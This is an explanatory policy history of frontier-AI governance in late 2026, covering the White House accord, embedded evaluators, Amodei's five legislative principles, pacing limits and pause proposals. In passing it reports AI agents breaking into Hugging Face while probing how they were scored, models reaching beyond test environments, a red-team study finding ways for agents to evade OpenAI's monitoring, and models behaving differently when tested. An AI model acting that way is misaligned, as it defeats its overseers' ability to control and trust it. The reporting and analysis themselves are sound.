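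Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers usually end up with higher prices or worse products. An agreement between companies to improve AI models more slowly could look like such a limit. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and argued for a different way of organising safety talks.

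Whether a slowdown would protect the leader depends on whether companies limit how capable their models can be or how fast they can improve. Suppose one developer's best model scores 100 on some agreed scale and a rival's scores 90. If nobody may go above 110 for a year, the rival can catch up. If each company may improve by only five points a year, the leader can stay ten points ahead. Amodei's call for limits on the "rate" of progress sounds closer to the second rule, though he did not specify one. Either rule could hurt newcomers, since hosting a team of evaluators costs a small company proportionately more. The June proposal would partly avoid this by exempting models below a computing threshold.

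The replies of Anthropic's rivals are some evidence against the charge. Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed the plan, though they had good reason to reject it if it mainly kept Anthropic ahead. They may have thought the danger was real, or that all the large companies would gain an advantage over smaller ones, or that they gave up little by endorsing it. In any case, a policy that helps Anthropic could still make people safer. The charge is a good reason to have governments rather than companies set the limits, but not to reject limits altogether.

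### Can embedded evaluators be independent?

Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf's criticism, which did not depend on anyone's motives, was that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and that such monitoring does not work without that threat.

Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and he argued that an evaluator doing similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for $80,000 would eventually apply to join the company. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, he said, the money would probably come from funders who had also invested heavily in Anthropic. He thought the likely result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in a fraud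 scandal. He cited the blogger SE Gyges, who argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and that the company could withdraw any authority it gave METR.

METR's earlier work supports both sides. It had advised Anthropic on its first safety framework, so it was partly judging a system it had helped to design. But METR also took part in the Hugging Face investigation, which produced a detailed and embarrassing account of OpenAI's agents after only six days on site. Outsiders with access can evidently learn and publish things that are unwelcome to a company. In this case, OpenAI allowed the access, and did so after the damage had occurred.

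Anthropic's record also gives some reason for caution about a promise that it can revise alone. In February 2026, it had replaced its commitment to pause with recommendations for the whole industry. Amodei's June essay partly answers Karpf. In it, he wanted the government to authorise and inspect the evaluators and to have the power to block a release, which would supply much of the legal force that Karpf found missing. Amodei returned to legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Until a law existed, however, the evaluators could report a problem but could not make Anthropic fix it.

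### Staying or leaving

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter in Transformer to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and urged those who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He admitted that he had minimised colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that his research was harmless in order to continue it. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would solve it in time.

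Coxon had left the industry a month earlier. Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September, although he too thought the risk of catastrophe was far too high. If employees followed Bengio's advice and left, the companies would lose skilled staff and might slow down without any agreement between governments. They could also lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous decision, leaving the work to people who worry less. Which effect is larger depends on whether safety-minded employees can stop or delay a model, and the companies publish very little information about that.

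## Late September to December 2026: the White House accord and proposed limits on capability

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Dario Amodei asked every frontier developer to slow down, six American companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. President Trump wanted them to press ahead and police themselves. By early December, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed industry-wide limits, while some researchers and politicians wanted to stop the largest training runs.

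### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's new name for AI in general. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

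1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
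4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The clause on hacking followed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, TechSpot found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks the accord, and noted that companies seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump also suggested a committee to oversee the industry, but Kanchwala writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super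 Intelligence Accord* that it is unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would carry any force.

All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, which were stricter about when to stop but looser about who checks.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company defines risks it would consider intolerable | None in the four layers |
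| Duty to stop | No development or release if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | None in the four layers; companies fix the problems they identify |
| Deadline | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None in the four layers |
| Outside checks | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| Board oversight | No specific duty | An independent board committee |
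| Penalty | None | None |

The accord addresses a weakness that Stelling and colleagues had found: most companies' safety frameworks did badly on internal audit. But an auditor who checks whether controls work as intended must accept the company's view of what those controls are for. A developer could therefore pass every audit while training a model that its own Seoul threshold should have stopped.

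Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as complete and credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger but could not make executives act. The board committee in the fourth layer might help if warnings reach it without going through the same executives.

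The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement, covered the accord in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The same issue introduced Team Human, a new public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, which the accord would not provide.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and these don't show up in a test of the model alone. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises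 a test.

Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator. Still, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the model was in development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented the attack.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

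The first major result came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei had based his September case for slowing down partly on this acceleration, which outsiders had largely had to take on trust.

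Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Other experts cannot examine it and reach their own view, so they still have to trust someone else's.

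Readers therefore depend heavily on METR's independence, which the blogger SE Gyges had already questioned. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Anthropic expects evaluators not to own shares in the company they assess, but that rule would not cover friendships.

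More evaluators would help, since they are unlikely to all have the same ties. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief and the leader of OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out ways to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evaluators from several organisations would monitor these figures and could check them repeatedly. A sudden shift of computing power towards training a new model, for instance, would be hard to reconcile with a promise to slow down.

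The most detailed published result at OpenAI concerns the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing it with deep access. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns by earning rewards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The Hugging Face break-in alone gave OpenAI enough reason to do this, but the outside test identified a specific gap, and OpenAI let METR publish it.

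### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

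The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and which rules applied. Both could be partly true, because a company that gives evaluators access still needs rules about who may share what information, and staff can break a reasonable rule for a good reason.

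The case matters for outside checks because evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. Six people, or even sixty, cannot read everything a frontier developer produces. An employee who mentions an odd test result, or says that a manager overruled a warning, may save evaluators weeks of searching. If employees believe that talking informally with an evaluator could end their careers, they will stick to approved answers, and the evaluator will see mostly what the company has chosen to show. This can happen even if OpenAI had proper grounds for the dismissals.

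A written rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would reduce the problem, especially if someone outside the company judged alleged breaches. In 2024, the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter asked for an anonymous way to reach an independent expert body. Embedded evaluators could fill that role only if employees can speak to them safely.

### Amodei's five principles for legislation

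Amodei had signed the accord, but by the end of November he was arguing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". If even one company refused to take precautions, he wrote, it could endanger the public. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 30 November, he proposed a federal law based on five principles, which Stanton (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

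1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. It discloses serious incidents and shares key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and other key risks to national security. The government can block a model's release, and also its training or internal use, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions.
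3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer must admit them with roughly employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** The law prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle goes further than Amodei's June proposal, under which the government could block releases but a developer could still use a dangerous model for its own research. The list of dangers also includes other national security risks, which would give a regulator more room to respond to unforeseen threats, though bias and harm to users' mental health would still fall outside its powers.

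To keep China from overtaking American companies in the meantime, Amodei wanted export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wanted to block China's remote access to data centres, improve security against theft, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a rival's model.

### How a waiting period would work

The fourth principle requires distinguishing acceptable from dangerous uses of AI in AI research. Amodei did not object to developers using AI to write code for filtering data or to make their chips run more efficiently, as they had for years. He wanted to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, that model builds the next, and people neither intervene nor understand what is happening. He thought AI could not do this yet but might be able to soon.

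He prefers to draw the line with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

The wait would limit how quickly AI models could build their successors. Even if each model built the next almost instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. This limit holds however clever the models become, so it would matter more as AI research speeds up than it would now, when other work takes up most of the time between models and the previous model can keep helping during the wait.

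A company could undermine the rule by developing its models in many small steps, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable than the last. Outsiders also cannot see how a company uses a model internally, so enforcement would probably depend on embedded evaluators.

### What Anthropic has adopted so far

Anthropic began following some of these principles before any law required it to, but it chose a waiting period of only 14 days. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow. The company also delayed starting to train its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving capabilities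 to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following.

Anthropic said it used the extra time to improve security and alignment, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In February, Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with one that depended more on competitors. In November, it delayed a training run by six weeks although no rival had agreed to do the same. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and The Straits Times saw the shortness of the delay as a sign of pressure from investors. But Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's price is little evidence of why investors bought, but it gives no sign that the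 delay frightened them.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, sharply criticized the 14-day wait. In September, he had compared frontier development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the second figure to 85. He calculated that if people lose control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would gain them 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain them between 12 and 18 months.

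Häggström assumes that research does not advance during each wait, which he acknowledges makes his figure generous to Anthropic. But the figure leaves out the six-week delay and Anthropic's other measures, which Amodei presented as first steps.

Their deeper disagreement is about whether one company should act alone. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position that the writer Scott Alexander had criticised and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin had defended. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His case for continuing depends largely on companies being able to build AI safely. If they can, Häggström's comparison with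 a driver who cannot see the edge is misleading.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits that rise over time

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted frontier developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) reported that Altman wrote that the limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases" and as people's own capabilities grow.

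Altman and Brockman argued that alignment alone might not be enough, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

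The proposal resembles the capability thresholds in safety frameworks, except that all companies would follow the same limits instead of choosing their own. A shared limit would make it harder for one company to justify crossing it by pointing to a competitor. Unlike a limit on the rate of progress, it would also let rivals catch up with the leader.

The effectiveness of the limits depends heavily on who decides that safeguards are good enough to move on. If each company decides for itself, the limits would have the same weakness as the safety frameworks. Developers would also need an agreed way to measure when a model has reached a limit.

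### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. When a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

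perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

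The average before taking the exponential is the model's loss. Developers minimise it during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Loss and perplexity always rise and fall together, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

Pachocki published how OpenAI's pretraining loss had changed since GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this showed competitors where the company stood, but considered shared safety measures more urgent, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes was not sure that perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A developer could therefore build a better model without exceeding a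 limit of 10²⁶ operations, like the threshold in California's law, but the improvement would show up as a lower loss.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and offered to work on shared measures. He considered loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

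His first objection is that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. The figures below compare loss with an index of overall capability. They come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
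|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit, but o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index, would not have.

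Second, a developer can change the number without changing much else, for instance by adjusting the training data or the format of the test text. The number also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models both give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 2²⁰, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 20, the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2, even though they predict the sentence equally well. Counting per character would solve that particular problem. OpenAI and Anthropic also each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values. A common limit would require a common test text, which developers would have to keep out of their training data.

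Third, a cap on pretraining loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought could be more dangerous. Paul Christiano's worry about loss of control supports Kaplan's view, since it concerns agents trained with reinforcement learning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI scored them.

These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements", so the two scientists' positions are closer than their exchange might suggest. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two relate more directly to the dangers but are harder to measure. A model that can evade monitoring might hide that ability in a test, and METR remained unsure how to interpret much of its evidence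 on research speed even with access to Anthropic's internal data.

None of these measures directly shows how far a model's capabilities exceed people's, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Developers would still have to decide what loss or index score corresponds to an acceptable gap.

### Calls for a pause or a ban

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued for stopping the biggest training runs indefinitely at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November. The moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Hendrycks said he had once favoured narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, and now "we're going to need a more blunt intervention."

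He would exempt specialised systems, such as voice models and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, according to Constantin (2026) in *DealBook AGI panel*. They could use the time to make those models more reliable and secure, and to help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for the near future. The largest training runs need huge data centres full of specialised chips, and inspectors could monitor those without monitoring everyone's computer. His objection becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts. If the computing power needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a run that required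 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to monitor thousands of smaller facilities, or the pause would have to end before then.

A pause has one practical advantage over Amodei's and Altman's plans. An inspector only has to check whether a very large training run is under way, not how much more capable a model has become or whether its safeguards are adequate. The drawback is that researchers would have to work with existing models, and Amodei has argued that they learn most about new dangers from more capable ones. Hendrycks could reply that by his own account the models of 2026 already provide plenty of evidence.

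In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objected that the ban would cover systems people already use. A ban that applies only to superintelligence itself may come too late, since the system would already exist, but a list of precursor traits broad enough to stop a company in time is likely to include some current products.

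In November, Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The ban is close to Amodei's fourth principle, although a waiting period would let a company use a new model for AI research after it ended.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and that a veto-proof majority was unlikely. He also thought it important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies", and expected independent scrutiny and the disclosure of errors to influence companies and increase demand for regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful about Congress. She thought Republicans had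 "seen the consequences of their inaction" in the midterm elections and might work with Democrats on AI safety.
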